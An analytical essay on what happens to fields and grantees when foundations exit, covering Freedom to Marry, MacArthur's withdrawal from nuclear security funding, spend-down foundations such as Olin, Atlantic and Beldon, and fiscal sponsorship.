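Freedom to Marry had always planned to close once it won. It spent its last months publishing detailed accounts of its methods and closed in early 2016. The collaborative also closed in 2016, after producing its own history, *Hearts & Minds*. Matt Foreman of the Haas Fund, the collaborative's former co-chair, described it in *Washington Monthly* (2016) as a crucial and largely unknown force.

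There was a good case for closing both bodies, since they existed for one purpose and donors could move their money without having to shut anyone down. But the working group had justified putting marriage first partly by promising an organisation that would serve the rest of the movement, and two of that organisation's main parts were now gone. The state groups had no such clear point at which to close. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors to Gay Causes Consider Their Next Steps* (2014) had already found funders unsure what to support next. In December 2015 the Empire State Pride Agenda, whose foundation had been one of the collaborative's larger grantees, announced that it too would close.

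Some money moved to new work. The Haas, Jr. Fund's *Proteus Fund*, a list of its grants, shows $750,000 for the marriage collaborative in 2015, then $150,000 to $200,000 a year until 2019 for a successor concerned with human rights and religious liberty. Haas may have given more through other channels, but its listed annual support fell by about three quarters.

Groups that had opposed same-sex marriage kept operating. In November 2015 Houston's voters repealed an ordinance that protected gay and transgender people, among others, after a campaign that warned of men in women's bathrooms. North Carolina restricted transgender people's use of public bathrooms the next year. By 2025 more than half the states had restricted medical transition for minors and barred transgender girls from girls' school sports, and that June the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on such treatment for minors. The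 marriage campaign had won by stressing how much gay couples resembled everyone else, which did little to prepare voters for questions about sex and gender.

In 2026 same-sex couples can still marry in every state. When the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested reconsidering *Obergefell* too. Congress responded that December with the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires the federal government and every state to recognise same-sex marriages performed where they are legal. It does not require states to perform them, so states could stop issuing licences if *Obergefell* were overturned. In November 2025 the Court refused to hear a Kentucky official's request to overturn the ruling.

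Public support for same-sex marriage is high but no longer clearly rising. Why Marriage Matters' *Marriage is About Love, Commitment & Family* puts it at 72 per cent overall and 56 per cent among Republicans. Gallup's May 2025 poll found 68 per cent support overall and 41 per cent among Republicans, down from 55 per cent a few years earlier. The Williams Institute's *Perspectives on Marriage Equality in 2024* (2024) surveyed 484 married gay, bisexual and transgender people and found that most were worried that the right to marry would be overturned.

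## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large foundation in Chicago, had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, and many of the field's research institutes and campaign groups depended on it. It stopped because it no longer expected to succeed, at least by its own deadline, whereas Freedom to Marry closed because it had won.

### The early programme and Nunn-Lugar

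In 1984, when MacArthur set up its programme on peace and security, 75 foundations were making grants in that area. Ten years later only 25 were. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) takes these counts from Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice-president. MacArthur stayed, and by 2020 it had made roughly 2,000 grants worth $550 million, according to *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020). Some of that money went to conflict resolution and other work that was not about nuclear weapons.

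The most important result MacArthur claims a part in is the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its successor states had little money to guard its weapons. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored a law that authorised $400 million to secure and destroy the weapons. MacArthur says the bill met opposition at first, and that studies it had supported helped win the votes.

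Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), which began its own nuclear programme in 1983, also takes credit for the groundwork. Both could be right. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon traces the plan to scholars at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution, and says that MacArthur and Carnegie were the main funders of such work. But Krepon acknowledges that he received grants from both. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), an outside study, relied most on the recollections of people who had worked on the law. The foundation reports it used came mostly from Carnegie, so MacArthur's share of the credit is harder to check.

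Claims about the whole period are weaker still. In the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's programme for much of that time, said that the number of warheads worldwide had fallen from 68,000 to about 12,700, and that the weapons might have remained in place without its grantees' thinking. The end of the Cold War and the treaties between Washington and Moscow must account for most of that fall. Wallerstein himself said that many analysts doubted private money had done much to end the Cold War.

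### One goal for a whole field

Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and inherited 18 programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, she cut back heavily and put much of the money into four "Big Bets", large, time-limited programmes that aimed to transform their fields. One was Nuclear Challenges, which the board endorsed in December 2015.

The MacArthur Foundation aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. Every nuclear weapon requires such material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. By 2015 governments had cut their arsenals from 70,000 warheads to fewer than 16,000, but they had not reduced their stocks of the material proportionally. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the remaining material was enough for tens of thousands more weapons.

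*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew et al., 2020) sets out the chain of events the foundation was counting on. Grants would pay for policy research, unofficial talks between countries and training, which would make officials better informed and keep rival governments talking. By 2025 the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits that restrain the spread and use of nuclear weapons, would be stronger and more stable. Governments would then negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030 and carry it out.

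MacArthur could pay for the first steps, but the later ones depended on governments. Donald Trump's election in 2016 made those later steps much less likely, since he had campaigned against several of the agreements the plan relied on. In 2017 the board responded by putting more money into protecting the regime. It also dropped some older work, including grants on security between India and Pakistan. Yet Gienapp and colleagues, of the evaluation firm ORS Impact, found that the foundation did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected. It still aimed for a global agreement by 2030, but most of its new money went toward trying to prevent setbacks.

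### No line of sight

ORS Impact had been following the programme since 2017. For its main report, it gathered evidence between May 2019 and June 2020 from interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of what members of Congress were saying. By then MacArthur had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations under the strategy.

The evaluators found that grantees had achieved results, mostly in single countries. Grantees had helped close a plutonium plant in South Carolina and contributed to a decision to fund research on running American naval submarines on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. They had helped develop options for Japan's surplus plutonium and for long-term storage in Finland. They had also kept unofficial talks going as relations between governments worsened.

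The later steps were not happening. The United States had pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. A proposed treaty to end the production of weapons material had stalled at the United Nations, and the evaluators doubted that grantees could do anything about the causes. Grantees had made progress with only a few members of Congress. Two of the four measures of the regime's health, the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons, had not worsened, but the evaluators could not connect either to the grants.

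The evaluators found no clear "line of sight" from the work to a stable regime by 2025 or to the agreement that was supposed to follow. They added that the outlook might improve if the political landscape changed and MacArthur revised its theory of change and its grants. They also listed remaining opportunities, such as Japan's stated willingness to dispose of plutonium and the lack of rules for new kinds of reactor.

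MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, earlier than it had planned. It told grantees by email in February 2021. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he hadn't expected it and wasn't sure anyone he knew in the field had.

### Why should one failed goal end everything?

The foundation said it was leaving because it did not see how it could reach its goal. John Palfrey, who had succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, later gave a more general reason, that a foundation that never ends programmes can't change with the times or take on different grantees. MacArthur wasn't short of money, and unlike some foundations it had no plan to spend its endowment and close.

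Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a small research and advocacy group in Washington, found the decision puzzling. In the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, he asked why the board had not moved its money to other nuclear work with a better chance of results. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a larger group and one of MacArthur's main grantees, called the decision "a big blow for the field". She later complained that MacArthur had never explained why it didn't choose a more promising approach to the same subject. She also pointed out that Emma Belcher, who headed the nuclear programme, had left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, just as a new president was reviewing everything. Rohlfing believed nobody was left inside MacArthur to argue for the work, though she added that she couldn't speak for the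 foundation.

In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon objected to the test itself. He argued that big problems are hard to eradicate, so a funder should manage them and count every year without a nuclear explosion as a success.

All of these critics had received MacArthur's money, and the Arms Control Association's statement ended with an appeal for donations. Krepon's standard is also too easy to meet. If every year without a nuclear war justifies the grants, no funder could learn that its money was making no difference. Kimball told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s and that quick progress was unlikely. That is a good criticism of the goal MacArthur set in 2015, but a grantee would have needed some courage to make it then, when the foundation was about to award $100 million.

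Kimball's original question is still fair, and the evaluation doesn't answer it. The evaluators tested one strategy against one set of deadlines. They did not compare it with other ways of reducing nuclear risk, or compare nuclear risk with other causes MacArthur might fund. The board may have had good reasons to prefer those causes, but "no line of sight" was a reason to drop the goal and is little evidence about the field.

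### The last $30 million

MacArthur eased the effect of its exit with about $30 million of final grants, which it called the capstone and had fully committed by the middle of 2022. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme at the end, wrote that they were now paying less attention to particular policy results and more to who worked in the field and what ideas they had.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of these grants. The evaluators held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders. They rated four groups of grants:

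| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Keep core organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

(On the evaluators' scale, "mixed" is better than "some".)

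The core organisations highly valued MacArthur's flexible, multi-year funding. All ten tried to replace it, and nearly half found some form or amount of replacement. "Good progress" seems a generous description, since more than half had found nothing and the evaluators don't say how much the others raised. A couple of the ten thought that they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. Some grantees made clever use of their last grants. Chang and colleagues mention one that used its award to attract matching money from a private donor, and another that proposed to endow a permanent fellowship in nuclear policy.

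MacArthur was paying to recruit newcomers to the field while its own departure made it harder for anyone to employ them. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The people who had led the field for decades were presumably the safest in their jobs.

The evaluators also found that the field had not engaged the public or built political power behind its aims. Carl Robichaud, then in charge of nuclear grants at Carnegie, had described this long-standing weakness to Longley in 2020, saying that nuclear issues lack natural political constituencies. The tobacco coalitions could turn to the cancer and heart charities, which had their own donors, and the marriage campaign had gay people and their families in every county, but few people outside the nuclear field would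 notice if one of its policy institutes closed.

Tax law made the field's lack of political work harder to fix. MacArthur either kept each project grant below the project's non-lobbying budget or barred grantees from lobbying with its money. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, could name only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that did serious political work, the Ploughshares Fund and the Council for a Livable World. In 15 years in the field, she could recall only one time anyone had hired a public relations firm to help nuclear experts with their message. That was during the successful campaign to ratify New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

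MacArthur's staff said the exit taught them that a funder should have a concrete exit plan from the start and talk about it clearly. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that the Big Bets as a group were ending on schedule, but the nuclear one had ended early.

### How much the field depended on MacArthur

In 2021, MacArthur provided $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget, or a quarter. If the association's costs were spread evenly across its 11.5 full-time staff, that would pay for about three of them. The money was general support, so losing it would affect all the association's work. Kimball said the association had a good plan for replacing it, and he was still running the organisation in 2024. Tierney's centre relied less on MacArthur and expected to adjust. Toma said the groups in most danger were those with few other large funders.

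Estimates of MacArthur's share of funding for the field as a whole range from about a third to nearly half. Toma put private funding for nuclear issues at $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave $15 million, or 32 per cent. Rohlfing cited MacArthur's own estimate of around 45 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable total for philanthropic funding of nuclear issues. The usual source is the Peace and Security Funding Index, which an association of funders has published with Candid and its predecessor, the Foundation Center. The online version of the same data gives very different figures, which appear in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from about 2022 on the total for 2025.

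| Year | Published index | Online data, about 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $29.8 million | |
| 2016 | | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $48.1 million | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $37 million | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | | $27.2 million |

The 2013 figure comes from Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *The Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016), the 2017 figure from Candid and the same group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019), and the 2018 figure from Longley. Foundations may have reported some grants late, which would raise the online totals for earlier years and leave the latest ones too low. The online data may also include grants from one foundation to another, which the 2016 index leaves out to avoid double counting. If the fall after 2018 is real, it began before MacArthur decided to leave.

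Toma, who had led the funders' association, expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. She started with MacArthur's $15 million a year and subtracted the $10 million that Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, expected to give. Longview had hired Robichaud from Carnegie to help run its nuclear programme. Higher figures for MacArthur's giving would widen the gap. The $100.8 million that ORS Impact counted works out at about $17.5 million a year, which would make the gap $7.5 million. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives around $20 million a year, which would make it $10 million.

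The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, was also expected to replace MacArthur's funding but never did. It had planned to give about $10 million a year, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The fund shut down when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022.

Toma was highly confident that MacArthur's exit would drive experts out of the field, perhaps permanently, but she didn't think that funders should simply replace the foundation's funding. She thought that some funders kept favourite groups on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to do much, and that some of those groups should merge or close. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were already planning to merge.

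### The new consortium

Russia invaded Ukraine a year after MacArthur announced its exit, but the foundation did not reverse its decision, even when Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons. Rohlfing said that grantees had cut staff and that she expected some to close. Nobody seems to have published a count of closures. In 2025 Persbo and Seyle wrote of a "funding crisis", though they work for PAX sapiens, a peace organisation that was by then helping to fund the response.

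In response, Carnegie announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a funder collaborative, in April 2025. Its other backers included Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that they started with $10.2 million to spend over two years. Carnegie runs the process and passes proposals to the members. Each member decides what to fund, and matching money is available for the proposals it picks. If one member leaves, the others can carry on, which is an advantage over a field built around one foundation's strategy.

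The first round of grants showed how scarce money had become. Nearly 500 organizations and individuals applied and 12 received grants, worth $5.44 million in all, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the members could fund only about 8% of that amount. These figures suggest a field in poor financial health, even though the large number of applications is partly a sign of interest and many of the applicants may have been new to the subject.

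Carnegie has kept up its own giving. In 2020 it planned to spend about $8 million on nuclear issues. In October 2025 it announced $3.2 million for seven organisations studying new technology (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*), and in January 2026 it announced another $8.2 million for twenty organisations, eight of them chosen through the consortium (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). But the consortium's budget of about $5 million a year is less than a third of what MacArthur used to spend, and Carnegie and Longview would probably have given some of that money anyway. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, but the field is probably smaller than it was in the late 2010s and no longer shrinking as fast.

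Its aims have changed more clearly. Three of the 12 consortium projects concern nuclear weapons or conflict in space, and several deal with China. Others will model the effects of a nuclear war or look for ways to restore deterrence after it fails. Carnegie's own grants include research on how artificial intelligence affects nuclear risk. None of the 12 project titles mentions ending the production of weapons-usable material. All 12 are also named projects, so they offer little help to an organisation that needs to replace general support.

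The funders have also become more modest about what counts as success. James McKeon, who works on Carnegie's nuclear grants, told Axios that every day without the use of a nuclear weapon could count as a success. Krepon had argued much the same, though McKeon wanted to be more specific. New START expired in February 2026. In April, the consortium opened its second call for proposals, asking applicants for a credible path to reducing nuclear dangers but setting no single goal for the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, as a new member of the consortium. MacArthur is not on the list, although Palfrey said in 2024 that he expected the foundation to work on peace and security again in some form.

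## Foundations that spend all their money and close

MacArthur left nuclear security but kept its endowment, so it could return. A spend-down foundation gives away everything it has by a set date and then closes. Only 8 to 10 per cent of foundations plan to do this (Ostrower, 2011, *Sunsetting*), but the practice is spreading. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) cites an estimate that 19 per cent of family foundations set up between 2010 and 2014 meant to spend down, compared with 3 per cent of those set up before 1970. Part of that gap may exist because some older foundations that chose to spend down had already closed. The Gates Foundation, the largest in the United States, had long planned to close 20 years after its donors' deaths. In May 2025 Bill Gates replaced that plan with a fixed date, the end of 2045, and said the foundation would spend more than $200 billion by then.

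### Why donors choose to close

John Hunting, an heir to the Steelcase office furniture fortune, decided in 1998 that his Beldon Fund would spend all its money within ten years. He wanted to see the results, and he thought trustees too often "captured" a foundation after its donor died. Most of all, he believed environmental damage was too urgent a problem to put off. The businessman John M. Olin cared more about loyalty to his ideas. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right*, he did not want his foundation to outlast the trustees who best understood his ideals.

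Foundations that spend down can also make larger grants, though donors don't always have this in mind when they make the decision. Hunting told Ostrower that he would add it to his original list of reasons. Her earlier survey for the Urban Institute found that few limited-life foundations had linked their lifespan to their strategy. The Center for Effective Philanthropy later studied 11 closing foundations, and almost all their leaders said they were spending down to have more impact. Some of them may have thought of this reason after deciding, as Hunting did.

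### The arithmetic

American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year. Suppose the Alder Foundation sets aside $20 million for the Clean Wells Coalition and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. It can give the coalition $1 million a year for ever. If it instead spends the whole fund in ten equal yearly grants, each grant is $20 million × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰), or about $2.59 million.

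| | 5 per cent a year | Spent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | $1 million | $2.59 million |
| Total given after 10 years | $10 million | $25.9 million |
| Total given after 25 years | $25 million | $25.9 million |
| Total given after 50 years | $50 million | $25.9 million |
| Left after 10 years | $20 million | nothing |

The permanent fund gives more in total from the 26th year onwards. But money given sooner can have an effect sooner, and at a 5 per cent discount rate the two plans are worth the same today. Spending down is the better choice if a dollar given now does more good than $1.05 given next year. That could well be true of a nitrate bill close to passing, but it is less likely for testing wells, which someone will have to do every year.

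The Beldon Fund's experience was close to this model. It started with $100 million and spent nearly $120 million in ten years, according to its *FAQ*. After the first two years it gave between $9.5 million and $15 million a year in grants. The fund calls this three to four times what a permanent foundation of its size would give, though it is only two to three times a 5 per cent payout. A permanent foundation's running costs also count towards the 5 per cent, which may explain the difference.

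The faster plan makes the grantee's eventual loss larger. With the bigger grants, the Clean Wells budget would rise from $2 million to $3.59 million, and Alder's share of it from half to 72 per cent, all of which the coalition would lose when Alder closed. A trustee of the Mary Flagler Cary Charitable Trust, a New York foundation that closed in 2009, gave Ostrower a similar reason for not increasing its yearly grants, which was that charities would become twice as dependent on the trust just before it closed. Inside Philanthropy's *Going All In* points out that larger grants also give the funder more influence while it operates.

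### Olin and the law schools

The John M. Olin Foundation closed in 2005. According to National Review (2005), it had put more money into law and economics, the study of how laws influence economic behaviour, than into any other project. It spent $40 million on university programmes over about 15 years, and the law schools at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Virginia and Yale named theirs after Olin. It also gave money to conservative law students who wanted a national office for their new organisation, the Federalist Society.

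The political scientist Steven Teles studied these grants in his 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. According to Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, his most important finding is that lasting legal change needs trained advocates, public interest law firms and sympathetic judges as well as voters or interest groups who want it. Farrell and Kimberly (2009), in an online seminar on the book, describe how donors such as Olin paid for programmes inside many existing law schools, including Berkeley's, which was not conservative. Meanwhile, Henry Manne built up George Mason University's law school as an openly libertarian one.

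Placing the work inside universities helped it survive Olin's closure. A law school has tuition fees, alumni and tenured professors, so it can keep teaching a subject after the original donor has gone. The Federalist Society had members to sustain it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System* credits it with more than 200 law school chapters, more than 10,000 members and the lists from which Donald Trump picked possible Supreme Court justices in his first term. Trump turned on the Society in May 2025, complaining that it had given him bad advice about judges, but by then its members sat on courts across the country.

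Law and economics did less well by Olin's own standards. In Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008), the economist Robert Litan said that the movement had lost momentum and funding. He also blamed its age, and said it had become mathematical and hard to understand. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, summarises Teles as arguing that moderate liberals increasingly dominated the field, rather than the free-marketeers Olin had preferred.

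Olin closed his foundation so that it could not drift from his ideals, but he couldn't stop its grantees from doing so. Universities made the programmes permanent partly because scholars were free to choose the subject's direction. A foundation that was still making grants could at least have refused to renew their funding. The Federalist Society stayed closer to its original purpose, presumably because its members had joined for that purpose.

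Some conservatives thought these closures were a mistake. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy's War of Ideas* argued that the right would fall further behind in money because conservative donors were spending down their foundations while Carnegie, MacArthur and Rockefeller kept operating. That prediction may be correct, but the Federalist Society's later influence suggests that total spending is a poor measure of which side is winning.

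### Atlantic and the health reform campaign

In 1982, Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, set up the foundation in Bermuda that became Atlantic Philanthropies. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2021), the foundation decided in 2002 to spend everything, committed its last grants by the end of 2016 and closed in September 2020.

The deadline encouraged Atlantic to make "big bets" and to keep a reserve for unexpected opportunities. One of these was health reform, on which it had no programme. Its president, Gara LaMarche, thought a Democratic victory in 2008 would create a historic chance to pass a reform law. Atlantic paid for planning in 2007, and Health Care for America Now (HCAN), the coalition that Skocpol contrasted with the climate campaign, began work in July 2008.

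HCAN raised more than $47 million before the Affordable Care Act passed in March 2010, according to Soskis's *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*. Atlantic gave $26.5 million of this, which other accounts round to $25 million or $27 million. The member organisations contributed about $9 million, the investor George Soros $5 million and the California Endowment $4 million.

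Atlantic was based in Bermuda, so the American tax on lobbying grants didn't apply to it, and it could pay HCAN, a 501(c)(4), directly to campaign for a particular bill. Lauren LeRoy, who headed an association of health funders, said almost nobody else could have played this role.

The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, called the arrangement "unaccountable dark money". "Unaccountable" is a fairer description than "dark". Atlantic's president discussed the grant in speeches and interviews, but the foundation's legal home put it beyond the limits that Congress had set in 1969.

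HCAN worked in 43 states. It spent just under $20 million on advertising and more than $17 million on organising. State groups received 90 per cent of the organising money and signed contracts promising a set number of phone calls, meetings with politicians or press events. Before any bill existed, every member organisation signed a statement of shared principles. Groups that wanted a seat on the main steering committee also had to commit money and staff.

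Atlantic hired two consultants, Dan Cramer and Tom Novick, to evaluate the campaign before the bill passed. Their *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign* draws on interviews with nearly 70 people. They found that the shared principles had held the coalition together and that using existing state groups had let it grow quickly. The coalition was less effective in states with few such groups. The advertising helped in some targeted contests but had little overall effect in a year when interest groups spent $200 million on television advertisements about health care. HCAN's public pressure also strained its relations with the White House. The published version is a redacted summary, so outsiders can't see everything the evaluators told Atlantic.

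The evaluators didn't establish what the state groups would have done without HCAN's money. Many of the 36 people Soskis interviewed believed that outside pressure was essential, but few thought anyone could measure one organisation's share. Marc Stier, who ran HCAN's Pennsylvania campaign, warned that the contracts gave everyone a reason to exaggerate, since groups were paid for turnout and press coverage. At a board meeting in July 2010, even Feeney questioned whether Atlantic could tell if its money had made any difference. The chairman replied that the White House had praised HCAN's work, though Smith, in *HCAN's Sponsor*, reported that the White House had viewed it with some ambivalence.

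HCAN lost nearly all its funding soon after the bill passed. Its contributions fell from $19.5 million in the year to June 2010 to $0.2 million the year after, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *New Challenge for Health Coverage Advocates*. It was still active in 2012, when the Supreme Court upheld most of the law, but later dissolved. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning groups, describes its successor as a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) that houses other groups' campaigns. According to the Capital Research Center, this revival came some time after the 2016 election. In 2017 the Senate rejected a bill to repeal much of the law by a single vote.

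HCAN had won its fight, as Freedom to Marry later did, and the unions and community groups behind it still had their own members and income. But LaMarche had also hoped that the network of activists could work on immigration and voting rights. The central office had lost 99 per cent of its income and could do little to keep that network together.

### Beldon's grantees five years later

Beldon tried harder than most foundations to prepare its grantees. It told them from the start that it would last only ten years, and about five years before the end it gave many of them intensive training in fundraising. Grantees' final applications had to include budgets showing how they would replace its money. It closed in 2009, during a deep recession.

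Five years later, Cramer and Kehoe (2014) reported in *The Beldon Fund* that many grantees had cut programmes and laid off staff. Interviewees praised the training, but even the best programmes for raising money from individuals could not replace Beldon's large general support grants. The groups that did best had found new foundation money just as Beldon was leaving.

Four state affiliates of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, provide the most detailed figures. Beldon funded only the charities, but Cramer and Kehoe also give the budgets of their political affiliates:

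| State | Charity, 2008 | Charity, 2014 | Affiliate, 2008 | Affiliate, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $341,000 | $784,000 | $256,000 | $601,000 |
| Minnesota | $743,000 | $1,100,000 | $327,000 | $217,000 |
| North Carolina | $362,000 | $1,617,000 | $265,000 | $664,000 |
| Wisconsin | $505,000 | $395,000 | $312,000 | $588,000 |

All four grew overall, though prices rose by about 10 per cent over the same period and a large, unexpected gift increased the North Carolina group's 2014 budget. These groups are also a favourable sample, because Beldon had chosen to build them up and they worked in closely contested states that attract national donors.

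Beldon's grantees working on toxic chemicals had a harder time. Several funders seemed ready to take over as Beldon was closing, but some cut their grants or left, and total funding for the work fell. Safer States, a network of state campaigns, had to concentrate on fewer states, though in 2013 its members and allies were still following more than 110 bills in 29 states. In 2016 Congress overhauled the main federal law on chemicals, giving regulators more power but limiting what states could do on their own.

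Beldon had also set up environmental coalitions in its chosen states. Most survived in some form, but some groups left after the 2010 elections brought in less sympathetic politicians. Without grants to reward them, these groups no longer felt bound to cooperate, which some had seen as an obligation. In its impatience, Beldon had also pressed certain groups to merge, and this still caused tension between some of them five years later.

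Beldon's attempt to broaden the movement beyond environmentalists had mixed results. It invested heavily in the main national nurses' organisation, whose internal problems kept it from contributing much. A smaller grant to Barbara Sattler, a nursing professor at the University of Maryland, had a more lasting effect. She used it to develop a new alliance of nurses. By 2014 the alliance had more than 3,000 members and had begun to campaign on climate change and fracking as well as chemicals, but it was still short of money.

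### How far to trust the follow-up studies

Beldon set aside the money for the 2014 study, and its former staff and advisers helped choose whom to interview. Six of the 43 people on the list had worked for Beldon or sat on its board. Groups that had closed were less likely to have someone available to interview. Cramer and Kehoe had also written Beldon's 2008 evaluation, and Cramer had evaluated HCAN for Atlantic. For these reasons, the study's overall picture is probably too cheerful, though it reports plenty of failures.

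Ostrower interviewed 60 people in confidence. They included grantees of Beldon and Cary, who had less reason to flatter the foundations because both had already made their last grants. But she picked foundations that had planned their endings carefully. Atlantic paid for her earlier survey and gave Duke University $1.129 million for research that included studies of Atlantic's own closing.

Behrens and Gordillo questioned funders and non-profits separately and got very different answers. Sixty-four per cent of the foundations that had exited said they had helped grantees build capacity, but only 6 per cent of the non-profits reported such help. Nine in ten foundations with a formal exit plan said grantees had contributed to it, but no grantee said so. Nearly 80 per cent of the non-profits said losing the funder had harmed their work.

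The S.D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation commissioned the survey while preparing to close. It had complained that most published work on exits gave only the foundations' side. Only 18 non-profits that had lost a funder took part, and the survey did not match them with the foundations that had left them. Most of the foundations had ended one programme and stayed open. None of these studies followed every grantee of a closed foundation to count how many survived.

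### What helped grantees last

Early notice helps only if the grantee acts on it. The head of another closing foundation told Cramer and Kehoe that some grantees were "angry and in denial" even after five years of warnings. Notice works better when it comes with money. Cary promised 35 to 40 organisations a final gift for their endowments if they raised the same amount themselves, and most succeeded despite the 2008 financial crash. One grantee expected its new endowment to pay more each year than Cary's annual grant had.

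Endowments are expensive, though. At a 5 per cent payout, Clean Wells would need $20 million to replace Alder's $1 million a year, which is why a Beldon trustee thought endowments a poor use of money. A small group can also run out of cash while it owns an endowment it isn't allowed to spend, so Cary let some grantees take part of their gift as a cash reserve. The Kendeda Fund, which also closed, helped almost 40 grantees build reserves, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy. A reserve costs much less than an endowment and gives a group time to find another funder. Cary's grantees were mostly music and conservation organisations, which need to exist for decades, but a campaign for one law may not need to last that long.

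Members and permanent institutions seem to offer the best protection when a foundation closes, though the evidence comes from a few cases. The Federalist Society and HCAN's unions had members, while law and economics was based in universities, which meant that Olin lost control over it. Conservation Minnesota, the League's state affiliate, increased its donors from 198 to 1,058 in the three years to 2014, but Beldon's experience suggests that small donors seldom replace a large foundation quickly.

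The Gates Foundation has given its grantees 20 years' notice, twice as much as Beldon did. They will have a harder time finding another funder, because the foundation plans to spend $200 billion over those 20 years, an average of $10 billion a year, which is far more than any other American foundation gives.

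## Fiscal sponsors and pass-through funds

The group that succeeded Health Care for America Now has a name and a campaign but is legally part of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor lends its legal status, accounts and staff to such projects. The practice goes back to at least 1959, when a health research institute in Boston began offering it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*. Much fiscal sponsorship is not political. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Primer* gives the examples of a food pantry that takes donations through a church and a Cub Scout pack that takes them through a parent-teacher association. Foundations also fund campaigns through fiscal sponsors, which makes it harder to identify the funders.

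### Following one grant

A July 2024 Hewlett Foundation grant record, *New Venture Fund*, lists $650,000 for the Alaska Venture Fund, which aims to make Alaska's economy less dependent on natural resource extraction. The Alaska Venture Fund is not a legal entity, so Hewlett paid the New Venture Fund, a public charity in Washington, D.C., that sponsors more than 100 projects.

Private foundations must list their grants on a public tax return, so anyone can see that Hewlett paid the New Venture Fund. The fund, as a public charity, must tell the government who its largest donors are, but the IRS doesn't generally require it to name them publicly. New Venture Fund (2025) reported $628 million in contributions for 2024, and the public copy of the return lists 11 donors by amount, from $12.9 million to $123.8 million, without their names. The list covers only donors who gave at least 2 per cent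 of the total, or about $12.6 million, so a donor who gave $650,000 doesn't appear.

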